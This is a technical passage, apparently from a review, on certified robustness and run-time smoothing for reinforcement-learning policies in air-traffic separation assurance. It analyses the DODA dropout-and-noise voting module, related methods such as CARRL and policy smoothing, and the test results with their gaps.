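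An average of 70% can hide a mixture of good and bad states, which makes the gain much smaller:

| | Share of decisions | Right in one pass | Right in a vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar states | 60% | 90% | 99.1% |
| Unfamiliar states | 40% | 40% | 31.7% |
| All states | 100% | 70% | 72.2% |

The vote now adds 2.2 percentage points instead of 13.7. It makes the policy more reliable where it was already good, and less reliable where it most needed help. (These shares are invented.)

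Shared errors also shrink the gain from voting. If all five passes gave the same answer in half of all decisions and were independent in the rest, voting would raise accuracy from 70% per pass to 76.8%. Passes through one network use the same weights, so their errors are likely to overlap somewhat.

### Which mistakes a vote removes

These percentages compare a vote with a single noisy pass. Without DODA, however, the policy receives the state without added noise, and the vote compares less favourably with that baseline.

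Suppose a policy correctly slows an airliner down whenever the gap to the aircraft ahead is below 6 miles. The gap is now 5.8 miles, and each pass adds noise of up to a mile in either direction. The altered gap is below 6 miles in 60% of passes, so a majority vote over five passes slows the airliner down only 68% of the time, whereas the policy without noise would always do so. With thousands of passes, the probability approaches 100% again, and the vote reproduces the original rule.

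The vote helps when the policy is wrong only in a small range of inputs. Suppose the policy wrongly speeds up when the gap is between 5.0 and 5.3 miles, but acts correctly at nearby gaps. At a gap of 5.15 miles, the original policy always makes this mistake. With noise of up to a mile, only 15% of the perturbed copies fall in the bad range, so a vote of five makes the mistake 2.7% of the time.

A vote would also remove correct behaviour that is confined to a narrow range of inputs. If a policy has learned that one precise arrangement of aircraft needs an unusual action, the surrounding copies outvote it. When a policy wrongly speeds up at every gap from 3 to 8 miles, all the copies of a 5.15-mile gap lead to the same wrong action. Either kind of failure could occur in a new sector, and the vote alone doesn't show which it is.

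### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* uses this kind of vote to obtain a mathematical guarantee. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version that returns the most common answer over all possible noisy copies of the input. If two inputs are close together, most of their noisy copies coincide, so their vote shares can't differ much.

Suppose the noise on each input is uniform between $-L$ and $L$, and the winning action has a share $p$ of all possible copies. These copies fill a box with sides of length $2L$. Changing the inputs by amounts $\delta_i$ shifts the box. The fraction of the box that lies outside the old one is

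$$1-\prod_i\left(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2L}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\sum_i|\delta_i|}{2L},$$

provided that no single change exceeds $2L$. In the worst case, every copy that drops out had voted for the winning action and every new copy votes against it. The winner's share is then still at least $p - \sum_i|\delta_i|/2L$, and it keeps its majority as long as

$$\sum_i|\delta_i| < 2L(p-0.5).$$

The left side is the *L1 size* of the change, the total over all inputs. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states the theorem in this form. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021), Levine and Feizi prove a slightly more general version and trace the result to a 2019 paper by Lee and others (not the Lee of adaptive stress testing).

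With three actions, the winner may have less than half the votes. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives the limit on the total change to the input as $L(p_A-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two leading actions. For $L = 0.1$ and shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, this limit is 0.02, whereas the majority formula gives no guarantee.

Nobody knows the true share $p$, so it has to come from a sample. If $p$ were 0.549, five passes would all choose the winning action 5% of the time, since $0.549^5 = 0.05$. Five out of five votes therefore give a 95% lower bound of 0.549. With $L = 0.1$, DODA's noise level, the guaranteed change is

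$$2 \times 0.1 \times (0.549-0.5) \approx 0.01.$$

If an input is scaled so that 1 stands for 100 miles, this covers an error of one mile in one distance, or a tenth of a mile in each of ten distances. More votes help, but the limit can never exceed $L$:

| Unanimous votes | 95% lower bound on $p$ | Guaranteed total change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.473 | none |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.048 |
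| 100 | 0.970 | 0.094 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 0.100 |

Five is thus the smallest number of votes that can give any guarantee, and one dissenting vote out of five removes that guarantee by lowering the bound to 0.343. Levine and Feizi describe the usual practice for images as taking 64 samples to find the leading answer and then 100,000 new ones to estimate its share. The two sets of samples have to be separate, because using the same votes to pick the leading answer and measure its lead makes the lead look more certain than it is.

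Even then, the guarantee covers an ideal vote over all possible noise. If the winning action's true share of that vote is 0.549, a vote over five noise samples picks it only 59% of the time, so the advice could change without any change in the traffic.

The theorem also guarantees only that the action stays the same. If the smoothed policy wrongly holds speed at a crossing, it will also wrongly hold speed in all nearby states.

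### Noise that suits the input

A noise level that makes sense for a distance may be absurd for a speed. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses a separate half-width $L_i$ for each input. By the same overlap argument, the winning action then holds while

$$\sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{L_i} < 2p-1.$$

With $p = 0.9$, each input can change by up to 80% of its half-width. An engineer could use this to match the noise to each sensor's known accuracy.

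Levine and Feizi show how to take the vote without random sampling. Their method picks a random split point for each input and replaces the input with the middle of the interval it falls in. Two nearby values give different results only if the split point lands between them, and the proof still holds if one random number sets all the split points. If the inputs take only a limited number of values, a program can try every possible value of that number. For inputs rounded to hundredths and $L = 0.5$, that takes 100 passes and gives an exact guarantee with no sampling error.

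Predictable advice is desirable in aviation because the same traffic should lead to the same instruction. But at this setting, the policy receives only whether each input is above or below its split point on each pass. A policy trained on ordinary aircraft states would probably need retraining to use such coarse information.

### Why one decision is not a flight

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list three differences between certifying a classifier and certifying a policy. A classifier can flag an answer as unreliable, but a policy still has to act. Some wrong actions are far worse than others, while classification usually treats all errors alike. A policy's actions also change what it observes next.

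The last difference is the hardest to handle, because one changed action can lead to states that the earlier guarantees did not cover. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) points out that if the guarantee fails at a single step, a guarantee for the total reward built from per-step guarantees becomes useless or impractical to compute.

Being confident about a whole flight also takes more votes per decision. A 15-minute flight has 75 decisions, and each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all 75 bounds together, an engineer could allow each an error probability of 0.05/75, or 0.067%. Five unanimous votes would then be too few even to show that the winning action has a majority, and each decision would need 11.

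The proof for a single decision also assumes that the change to the input is fixed before the noise is drawn. During a flight, later disturbances can depend on earlier noise. The noise in one decision affects the action, and an attacker who sees the action can adjust the next disturbance. Even without an attacker, earlier noise affects where the aircraft goes, and a sensor's error may depend on the aircraft's position.

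### Guarantees for a whole episode

Kumar and colleagues avoid these problems by smoothing the whole episode. At each step, the policy receives one observation with bell-shaped noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and acts on it, without any vote. They then measure how often complete episodes succeed. If the success rate without disturbances is at least $p$, then with disturbances it is at least

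$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ is the total size of the disturbances, computed as the square root of the sum of their squares over all inputs and steps. The proof shows that an attacker who adapts to everything so far does no better, in the worst possible environment, than one who spends the whole budget on a single input at the first step.

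Suppose 99% of flights with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ avoid a loss of separation, and that every one of the 75 decisions then has an additional error of the same size:

| Error per decision | Total over the flight, $B$ | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.043 | 97.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.087 | 92.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.173 | 72.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.433 | 2.3% |

The guarantee disappears quickly because the total error grows with the square root of the number of decisions. Better performance without errors strengthens it only to a limited extent. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes to estimate each bound. If that many simulated flights all succeeded, the guarantee for a total error equal to $\sigma$ would still allow a failure in about one flight in 130.

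Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two simple control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill) and two Atari games, Pong and Freeway. They added noise during training as well. For pole balancing and a one-goal version of Pong, the average reward guaranteed under any attack was higher than what an unprotected policy achieved under a practical attack. The smoothed policies also did much better under attack than guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the guarantees were loose or their attack was weak.

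The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player scores 21 goals. The theorem allows for an early disturbance ruining everything that follows, although each round of Pong barely depends on the previous one. Continuous traffic in a sector may resemble the full game more than a single round. A guarantee for each crossing might therefore be more useful than one for an hour of traffic, provided the crossings are nearly independent.

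The theorem also needs the success rate $p$ in the environment where the policy will fly, not in the training sector.

### The trajectories an error could cause

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses policies that estimate a value for each action, meaning its expected future reward. For single decisions, it averages these values over the noise instead of counting votes, and obtains a radius within which changes to the input can't change the best action. If the two highest averages are 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\sigma = 0.1$, that radius is 0.029.

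One of their bounds covers whole episodes and uses percentiles of the total reward. With an error of up to 0.01 in each of 75 decisions and $\sigma = 0.1$, the median reward with errors is at least as high as the 19th percentile without them. With errors of up to 0.05, the same formula guarantees only the reward of the worst flight in more than 100,000, and that flight would probably include a loss of separation even with a good policy.

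In their other approach, a program computes which actions an error of a given size could cause at each step, simulates all the resulting paths, and reports the lowest reward among them. This gives tighter bounds than smoothing the whole path at once, but it needs an environment without randomness, and the number of paths can grow very quickly. If errors could lead to any of three actions at 10 of a flight's 75 decisions, one aircraft would have 59,049 possible paths, and two such aircraft would have about 3.5 billion combinations.

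Wu and colleagues applied these methods to nine ways of training a policy, using Pong, Freeway, pole balancing and a highway-driving simulation. In Freeway, more smoothing noise steadily improved the guarantees for three methods that explicitly train for robustness. It barely helped policies trained with standard methods, random noise or simple attacks. Pong tolerated much less noise, with suitable values of $\sigma$ between about 0.01 and 0.03, while the Freeway tests went up to 1.0. The guaranteed radius in Pong rose and fell with the movement of the ball.

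These results raise doubts about a module meant to improve safety without retraining. Adding noise during use gave strong guarantees mainly when the network had already been trained to handle disturbed inputs, and the right amount of noise varied widely between tasks. However, these results concern guarantees, and a vote can reduce failures without guaranteeing safety.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tries to tighten the bounds for Kumar's smoothed policies. It finds a lower bound on the average reward directly by optimisation, instead of first estimating the distribution of rewards.

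### Choosing for the worst case

A vote counts how many copies favour each action but doesn't account for how serious the consequences are. Suppose an aircraft could be in any of five equally likely states. Holding speed is safe in three of them and leads to a loss of separation in the other two, while slowing down is safe in all five. If the penalty is 1 for a loss of separation and 0.001 for a speed change, the average penalty is 0.4 for holding speed and 0.001 for slowing down. But a policy that picks the best action in each state would vote three to two for holding speed.

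*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) uses the action values to avoid this. Its method, CARRL, leaves the observation unchanged, finds the lowest value each action could have within the possible sensor error, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. In the example, the lowest value is −1 for holding and −0.001 for slowing down, so CARRL slows the aircraft down.

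Finding the exact minimum for a neural network is too slow for a robot in operation, so CARRL computes a lower bound. It passes the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. A ReLU unit outputs its input $z$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If $z$ could be anywhere from −1 to 3, the method encloses the unit's output between two straight lines, $0.75z$ and $0.75(z+1)$. Once every unit has such limits, the bound for action $a$ is a simple formula. If each input $s_i$ can be wrong by up to $\epsilon_i$, it becomes

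$$Q_L(a) = \sum_i A_{a,i}\,s_i + b_a - \sum_i \epsilon_i\,|A_{a,i}|,$$

where $A_{a,i}$ and $b_a$ come from the network's weights and these limits. The last term is the price of uncertainty, and it is highest for actions whose value depends strongly on inaccurate inputs. The bounding method that CARRL builds on runs 33 to 14,000 times faster than exact methods on small networks, and its bounds come within 10% of the true ones.

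Lütjens and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated robot that moved at 1 m/s and chose among 11 headings to avoid another agent. They disturbed the other agent's reported position with random noise or a deliberate attack, and ran 500 episodes per setting. As the disturbances grew, the unprotected policy's collisions rose sharply. Setting CARRL to allow for a larger error $\epsilon$ reduced collisions under both noise and attack. Everett and colleagues later added tests on Pong and against adversarial agents, and extended the method to policies that choose actions directly.

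Preparing for the worst case can also be too cautious. Suppose holding has a value of 1.0 at the reported position and slowing down has a value of 0.8, and a position error of up to 0.05 in either direction could lower these to 0.70 and 0.75. CARRL would slow the aircraft down, which gains 0.05 in the worst case but loses 0.2 if the reported position is accurate. If the values change linearly with position, holding is better for 90% of the possible positions, so a vote would nearly always choose it.

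Guo and colleagues raise this concern about CARRL and add that its bounds depend heavily on the type of learning algorithm. The problem would grow with the number of aircraft. With 12 intruders, D2MAV-A's state contains about 100 numbers. In the worst case, all of them are wrong by the maximum amount in the most harmful direction. If the errors were independent and uniform, and every input mattered equally, this case would lie about 17 standard deviations from the expected result.

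CARRL's bound also applies only to the value the network estimates, not to the reward the robot actually receives, as Kumar and colleagues note. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has produced the correct values. In a new sector, the network might overestimate the value of holding speed at every position within the sensor error, and the minimum over those positions would then be too high.

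## How does the combined module for aircraft separation work, and what did its tests show?

The combined module, DODA, makes five slightly altered copies of the current traffic state, runs each copy through the network with random units switched off, and selects an action by vote. Guo and colleagues tested it in three sectors where the policy had not trained. At the usual traffic density, the module reduced the number of aircraft that lost separation by 24% to 96%, depending on the sector. But in every sector, at least one of its two parts did better alone than the combined module.

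To make a policy safer, Guo and colleagues add a module after training instead of imposing hard separation constraints during training. Such constraints would make training intractable, because each aircraft's constraints would depend on what many other aircraft did. A module added after training can also, in principle, work with any policy.

### From one state to five votes

D2MAV-A's inputs are normalised, meaning that each one is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At every decision, each aircraft's module goes through four steps:

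1. It makes five copies of the state $s$, adds random noise to each, and cuts off any value that falls below 0 or above 1:

$$\hat{s}_j = \operatorname{clip}(s+\epsilon,\,0,\,1), \qquad \epsilon \sim U(-0.1,\,0.1), \qquad j = 1,\dots,5.$$

2. It runs each copy through the network five times. Each pass uses a new dropout mask that switches off units with probability 0.2, and each pass gives one action.
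3. For each copy, it works out what share of the five passes chose each action, then draws one action at random according to those shares.
4. It counts the five drawn actions, and the aircraft takes the most common one.

This adds up to 25 passes every 12 seconds. With D2MAV-A's layer sizes, one pass uses roughly 170,000 weights, so an ordinary processor can complete all 25 in well under a second.

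Guo and colleagues added the dropout masks to two hidden layers, presumably the two layers of 256 units just before the output. If so, the masks don't affect the attention network, which comes earlier and sets the weight given to each intruder. The passes for one copy can then produce different actions, but each intruder's weight stays the same across them, and only the noise can change it.

### How large is the noise?

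A range of 0.1 in either direction covers a fifth of each input's full scale. Guo and colleagues don't give the ranges they used for scaling, so the ranges in the table are plausible assumptions. The speed range comes from the later MAHAST tests.

| Input | Assumed range | Largest error the noise can add |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 100 miles | 10 miles |
| Speed | 156 to 346 knots | 19 knots |
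| Heading | 0 to 360° | 36° |

On these assumptions, the distance errors are about a thousand times larger than the 11-metre ADS-B errors in the air-taxi tests described earlier. They are also large compared with the 3-mile minimum. If an intruder is 4 miles away, it appears within 3 miles in 45% of the copies, and in 20% it appears more than 10 miles away, where the reward function gives no penalty.

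Cutting off values below 0 also raises the average. In this example, 30% of the copies show a distance of exactly zero, and the average over all copies is 4.9 miles instead of 4. Headings have a different problem. The headings 350° and 10° are only 20° apart but lie at opposite ends of the scale, so noise can turn 350° into 360° but never into 10°.

The formula has one symbol, $\epsilon$, for the noise on the whole state, which could mean one random number shared by all inputs or a separate number for each. A shared number would make all the distances in a copy too long or too short together, while separate numbers could make one intruder appear closer and another farther away. These are quite different errors to test the policy against, so anyone reproducing the results would need to know which version the program used.

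### One decision

The table shows an invented decision for an airliner approaching a crossing, with the nearest intruder 12 miles away. Distances are again scaled so that 1 stands for 100 miles. The other inputs would also contain noise. None of the passes produces the action to speed up.

| Noise on the distance | Distance in the copy | Passes that slow down | Passes that hold | Action drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
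| −0.09 | 3 miles | 5 | 0 | Slow down |
| −0.06 | 6 miles | 4 | 1 | Slow down |
| −0.03 | 9 miles | 4 | 1 | Hold |
| +0.02 | 14 miles | 3 | 2 | Slow down |
| +0.07 | 19 miles | 2 | 3 | Hold |

The vote is three to two, so the airliner slows down. In the third copy, the randomly drawn pass was the one that disagreed with the other four. If the draw were repeated on the same 25 passes, the module would slow the airliner down 89% of the time and hold its speed 11% of the time. Counting all 25 passes would give 18 votes to 7, and the airliner would always slow down.

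The random draw also makes most of the computation unnecessary. Picking one of five independent passes at random gives each action the same probability as running a single pass:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P_j(a)\right] = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Pr\left(a_j^i = a\right) = \Pr\left(a_j^1 = a\right).$$

Here $P_j(a)$ is the share of passes for copy $j$ that chose action $a$, and $a_j^i$ is the action from pass $i$. So a module with one pass per copy, five passes in total, would choose each action with the same probability as the published module, which uses 25. The extra passes would matter only if the module took the most common action for each copy, or used the shares for something else, such as an alarm.

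DODA has no alarm and never passes a decision to another controller, and a vote of three to two leads to the same command as a vote of five to nothing. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) suggested in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* that a system should alert a human controller when aircraft can't keep 3 miles apart. A close vote might be a useful trigger for such an alert, although the earlier tests of dropout suggest that many dangerous situations would produce no disagreement.

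Guo and colleagues don't specify whether each pass takes the most probable action or samples one from the policy's probabilities. They also don't say how ties are broken. Five votes over three actions would split two, two and one 37% of the time if all three actions were equally likely.

### Each part used alone

To find out how much each part contributes, Guo and colleagues tested four versions of the same policy:

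- **Baseline:** D2MAV-A receives the state without added noise, and the module is off.
- **Augmentation:** The policy makes one pass for each of five noisy copies, and the most common action wins.
- **Dropout:** The policy makes five passes on the original state with different masks. The module then draws one action according to the shares, without a vote.
- **Both:** The module follows all four steps above.

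By the same argument as before, the dropout version behaves exactly like a single pass with dropout switched on. If four of its five passes output "hold speed" and one outputs "slow down", the aircraft has a 20% chance of slowing down. This version therefore adds randomness to the policy but doesn't correct it by majority vote. Only the two versions that use noise could benefit from voting.

Guo and colleagues trained the baseline policy in sector A without DODA, using the network settings from the D2MAV-A study. The settings listed in that study include neither a dropout rate nor a penalty on large weights. The Bayesian interpretation of the spread requires a policy trained with dropout, and it is unclear whether this one was.

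### Training in one sector, testing in three

All the tests used BlueSky. Guo and colleagues trained the policy in sector A, the simplest of four route layouts, and then ran it in B, C and D with its weights frozen. A and B come from the D2MAV-A study, but C and D are new layouts, different from the sectors C and D in that study. The earlier results support treating A as the simple case. When Brittain and colleagues trained a separate D2MAV-A policy for each sector, the policy for A needed 3,994 runs to reach a perfect average over 150 runs, and the policy for B needed 17,390.

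Each run started with one aircraft on every route, and more aircraft entered at random intervals of 3 to 6 minutes. BlueSky supplied the positions. Guo and colleagues describe no simulated sensor errors, so the only noise seems to have come from the module itself.

The score is the number of aircraft that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another. Guo and colleagues don't state how many aircraft each run contained, but it was almost certainly 30, because the D2MAV-A tests used 30 and the best DODA scores are exactly 30.00.

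For scoring, an aircraft's flight ended when it left the sector or lost separation. Each aircraft could therefore fail only once, and the score does not measure how close two aircraft came or how long they stayed too close. If the simulator also removed aircraft that had lost separation, each failure made the sector less crowded for the rest.

### Results at the usual density

The table shows the average score for each version, with the average number of aircraft that lost separation in brackets, assuming 30 per run.

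| Sector | Augmentation | Dropout | Both | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 28.60 (1.40) | 27.21 (2.79) | 27.60 (2.40) | 24.60 (5.40) |
| C | 29.93 (0.07) | 30.00 (0) | 29.81 (0.19) | 25.69 (4.31) |
| D | 25.40 (4.60) | 26.20 (3.80) | 25.05 (4.95) | 23.48 (6.52) |

Without the module, D2MAV-A performed much worse in a new sector. It averaged 29.99 when it trained and flew in sector A, but in sector B, 18% of aircraft lost separation, or nearly three pairs per run.

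Scores in sector B are the easiest to interpret, because Brittain and colleagues had already tested other policies there. A policy trained in B scored a perfect 30, and one that chose actions at random scored 10.36. The policy from sector A scored 24.60, so it kept 73% of the B-trained policy's advantage over random actions. The combined module raised this to 88%, and augmentation alone raised it to 93%.

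In sector C, all three versions of the module prevented nearly all losses of separation, and dropout alone prevented every one. In sector D, even the best version left almost four aircraft per run without proper separation, and the combined module prevented only about a quarter of the losses. Guo and colleagues suggest that the structure of the airspace might explain the differences between sectors, but they don't identify which features matter.

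Augmentation worked best in sector B, and dropout worked best in sectors C and D. The combined module came second in B and last of the three versions in C and D. Averaged over the three sectors, 2.02 aircraft per run lost separation with augmentation, 2.20 with dropout and 2.51 with both, compared with 5.41 for the baseline. The results are good evidence that each part helped in these sectors, but they don't support combining the two.

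Five of the twelve averages in the table can't be averages over 50 runs, although Guo and colleagues describe every figure that way. The total score over 50 runs is a whole number, so the average has to be a multiple of 0.02, and figures such as 27.21 and 25.69 are not. Some versions may have had a different number of runs, or the table may contain errors. The differences between the module's versions are often small enough for this to matter, but most of the gaps to the baseline are larger.

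### Heavier and lighter traffic

Guo and colleagues repeated the tests with aircraft entering every 2.6 to 3 minutes and every 6 to 10 minutes. They tested only the combined module and the baseline, so it is unknown how each part would have done alone. The table also includes the results at the usual density. The numbers in brackets are the aircraft that lost separation.

| Sector | Entry interval | Both | Baseline | Reduction in losses |
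|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.6 to 3 min | 26.40 (3.60) | 22.60 (7.40) | 51% |
| B | 3 to 6 min | 27.60 (2.40) | 24.60 (5.40) | 56% |
| B | 6 to 10 min | 27.83 (2.17) | 27.40 (2.60) | 17% |
| C | 2.6 to 3 min | 29.20 (0.80) | 18.80 (11.20) | 93% |
| C | 3 to 6 min | 29.81 (0.19) | 25.69 (4.31) | 96% |
| C | 6 to 10 min | 30.00 (0) | 28.00 (2.00) | 100% |
| D | 2.6 to 3 min | 24.40 (5.60) | 20.87 (9.13) | 39% |
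| D | 3 to 6 min | 25.05 (4.95) | 23.48 (6.52) | 24% |
| D | 6 to 10 min | 26.80 (3.20) | 26.17 (3.83) | 16% |

Guo and colleagues point out that the module prevented the most losses in heavy traffic mainly because there were more to prevent. The percentage of losses it prevented followed a less regular pattern. In D, it rose as traffic grew heavier. In B, it was slightly lower in heavy traffic than at the usual density, and in C it fell a little with each increase in traffic.

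Heavy traffic creates much more work, as a simple crossing shows. Suppose two routes cross at 90° and every jet flies at 450 knots. By the formula for crossing routes given earlier, an aircraft must be at least 4.2 miles ahead of or behind any aircraft on the other route. Each aircraft therefore blocks 8.5 miles of its own route to crossing traffic. At the average intervals in the three settings, the aircraft on each route are 21, 34 and 60 miles apart. If nobody changed speed, an aircraft would lose separation at the crossing about 40%, 25% and 14% of the time, respectively.

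The heaviest traffic creates about 60% more encounters than usual. The baseline's losses rose by 37% in B and 40% in D, so the policy probably made no more mistakes per encounter than before. In C, losses rose by 160%, far more than the extra encounters can explain. The policy must have handled many of them worse, perhaps because several aircraft reached the crossings at about the same time.

In all three sectors, fewer aircraft lost separation in heavy traffic with the combined module than at the usual density without it. Spacing aircraft 6 to 10 minutes apart also reduces losses, but it cuts the flow by almost half. In sectors B and C, the module at the usual density led to fewer losses than the wider spacing did without it, although the difference in B was small (2.40 against 2.60). In D, the wider spacing led to fewer losses (3.83 against 4.95).

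### How small were the changes?

None of these tests used a slightly altered version of sector A, such as one with a single route moved or one crossing angle changed by a few degrees. Guo and colleagues call the structures of the other sectors "quite different". The closest to a small change was in the entry interval. In heavy traffic, the shortest interval was 2.6 minutes, only 24 seconds below the shortest in training. But every interval in heavy traffic was short, whereas in training a short interval was usually followed by a longer one.

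There was no heavy-traffic test in sector A, so heavier traffic always came with a new layout, but the baseline results still allow a rough comparison of the two changes. Since almost no aircraft lost separation in the training sector, the new layout accounts for about 5.4 losses per run in B, and heavier traffic adds another 2. In D, the figures are 6.5 and 2.6. In C, traffic has the larger effect, adding 6.9 losses to the 4.3 from the layout. A policy can therefore seem to cope fairly well with a new layout and then do much worse when aircraft arrive slightly closer together.

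### A temporary aid during retraining

Guo and colleagues present DODA as an immediate improvement that a policy can use until it has adapted to a new sector through further training. Its usefulness depends on how long that adaptation takes. Brittain and colleagues took a D2MAV-A policy trained in one sector and continued its training on a random mixture of that sector and two others. The policy reached a perfect average over 150 runs after 908 further runs, or 15 to 20 minutes on one workstation, while a new policy needed 37,172 runs.

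The mixture included the sector the policy was already trained on, so a completely new sector might take longer. But even training from scratch takes only a few hours. If someone knows the new routes in advance and can simulate them, there is little reason to fly with the old policy and DODA instead. The module would be more useful for changes nobody had time to simulate, such as when controllers move routes at short notice because of a storm. The experiments didn't include such a change during a run.

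Guo and colleagues were also unsure whether DODA would help in tasks other than separation assurance. They planned to test it on standard reinforcement-learning problems and to study traffic that can also change altitude.

### DODA in the 2023 dissertation

Guo's dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, presents three frameworks. The first is DODA, which the abstract describes with the same combination of dropout and noisy inputs, and the second is MAHAST, the stress-testing method described earlier. Guo writes in the abstract that all three can be extended to reinforcement-learning policies for other applications, but reports no results from such an extension there. The abstract also does not mention altitude changes or an alarm based on the votes.

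The third is SESAME (Stepwise Explainable Separation Assurance Method), which explains a policy's advice to the people who use it. It trains a shallow *soft decision tree* to imitate the policy. At each question, a soft tree gives every branch a probability instead of choosing one. Because the tree has few levels, SESAME can show visually at each step how the inputs lead to an action.

SESAME could be awkward to use with DODA because a tree that imitates the policy can explain why the policy prefers to slow an aircraft down, but the command comes from a vote with random noise and random masks. In the invented decision above, the module would hold the airliner's speed 11% of the time even though 18 of the 25 passes favoured slowing down. An explanation to a controller would then have to include that the choice was partly due to chance.

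## What explains the module's gains, and what do its tests leave unproved?

The combined module reduced losses of separation in every sector and at every traffic density that Guo and colleagues tried. They write in their conclusion that dropout and noisy inputs "directly offset the uncertainties in unseen environments". The tests don't prove that explanation. The simulated position data seem to have contained no errors to offset, and the dropout part, as described, doesn't combine the results of its forward passes.

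### Which uncertainty could the module have offset?

Guo and colleagues define state uncertainty as noise in the observations, for example from sensors or communication. They argue that dropout alone can't prevent collisions in unseen environments because it doesn't deal with this noise. But in sector C, dropout alone prevented every loss of separation, and in sector D it did better than noisy inputs. One would expect these results if the tests included no state uncertainty. In that case, the noisy inputs must have helped for some other reason.

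The policy had never trained in these sectors, so model uncertainty was present. To offset it, a module would have to combine several candidate actions or act more cautiously when they differ. DODA's dropout part does neither, and differences between the actions never trigger a warning or a fallback. Guo and colleagues themselves describe run-time monitors that measure how close a system is to breaking its specification and can sometimes predict unsafe behaviour. DODA's 25 actions per decision could feed such a monitor.

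### Five dropout passes are equivalent to one

The previous section showed that drawing one action from five dropout passes gives each action the same probability as a single pass. The same is true of whole simulation runs. Let $\bar\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that one pass with a random mask chooses action $a$ in state $s$. If every pass uses a fresh mask, the probability of a particular run is

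$$\Pr(\text{run}) = \Pr(s_0)\prod_t \left[\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\prod_k \bar\pi(a_t^k \mid s_t^k)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the traffic at decision $t$, $a_t$ is the set of all actions taken then, and $k$ stands for each aircraft in turn. The number of passes appears nowhere in the formula. One pass, five passes and a thousand passes therefore lead to the same distribution of scores.

The scores for dropout alone therefore come from a policy that switches off random units and acts on the output without any averaging. This policy lost fewer aircraft than the baseline in all three sectors, so averaging can't explain the improvement.

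In Bayesian terms, each aircraft picks a random plausible network every 12 seconds and acts on its output. Gal and Ghahramani's simulated agent explored its surroundings in much the same way. Where the networks disagree, the method makes actions more varied, but a safety module should make them more cautious.

Only the vote over noisy copies appears to pool several decisions, but Guo and colleagues describe this step in two ways. In their background section, the augmentation method picks an action at random, following the distribution of actions from the noisy copies. In their method section, it takes a majority vote. If the tests of augmentation alone used the random pick, that version didn't pool decisions either.

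### Does the module remove randomness or add it?

Guo and colleagues don't specify how D2MAV-A chooses an action when the module is off. It could sample, drawing an action at random according to its three probabilities, or it could be *greedy* and always take the most probable action. The module has opposite effects in these two cases.

If the baseline samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, the vote could help by removing wrong actions chosen by chance. Suppose the aircraft should hold its speed throughout a 15-minute flight, and the policy gives holding a 90% probability and slowing down 10%. Over 75 decisions, a sampling policy slows the aircraft down 7.5 times on average, and a majority vote of five samples does so about 0.6 times. A greedy policy, which always takes the most probable action, never slows it down. The greedy policy would then be at least as safe as DODA, with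 one pass per decision and no noise.

Slips of this kind could be rare in the training sector and common elsewhere. Brittain and colleagues trained D2MAV-A with a bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out, but the bonus is at most 0.00011 per decision, compared with a penalty of 0.001 for a speed change. Training therefore gave the policy little incentive to keep these probabilities close together in familiar traffic. They could be much closer in a new sector, where sampling would do more damage.

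If the baseline is greedy, all versions of the module make its actions more random, which could help by breaking ties between aircraft. Each run starts with one aircraft on every route. Brittain and colleagues made every aircraft an Airbus A320, and Guo and colleagues probably did the same. If so, where two routes are equally long up to their crossing, the first two aircraft would arrive together unless one changes speed. A greedy policy that treats each as the one that should give way will keep slowing both down.

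If random masks reduce each aircraft's chance of slowing down at each decision to 90%, the two aircraft have an 86% chance of acting differently at least once in ten decisions. One difference may be enough, because it leaves the aircraft at different speeds, and the policy can use that difference. A majority vote over five masks would undo most of this benefit. It would raise each aircraft's chance of slowing down to 99.1% and cut the chance that the two act differently at least once in ten decisions to 16%.

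If ties were the main problem, dropout, which has no vote, should do better than augmentation. It did in C and D, but in B augmentation saved 1.39 more aircraft per run. The other explanation, that the module removes random slips, can't account for the gains from dropout alone unless each dropout pass took the most probable action while the baseline sampled its actions.

In its own papers, the group favours stochastic policies, which sample their actions. Brittain and colleagues write that these policies are especially useful when agents don't communicate and can't be sure what the others will do. Guo and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 when explaining why PPO is popular for this task. But neither study compares sampled and greedy actions from the same trained policy.

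Clipping is another possible cause of the gains. DODA clips every noisy input to the range from 0 to 1, while the baseline receives unclipped inputs. If the program scaled inputs by the size of sector A, and the training maximum was 80 miles, a distance of 140 miles in a larger sector would become 1.75. The module would clip this to 1, which is within the range the policy was trained on. In the invented policy from an earlier section, this alone would reduce the probability of holding speed from 97% to 88%. If the program scaled each sector separately, clipping would have no such effect.

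### Controls that would tell these explanations apart

All of these explanations make predictions that a few more simulations could check.

| Additional test | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| D2MAV-A with greedy actions and no module | How much of the gain comes from removing random choices |
| Dropout with one pass | Whether the program matches its description, since the score should be the same as with five passes |
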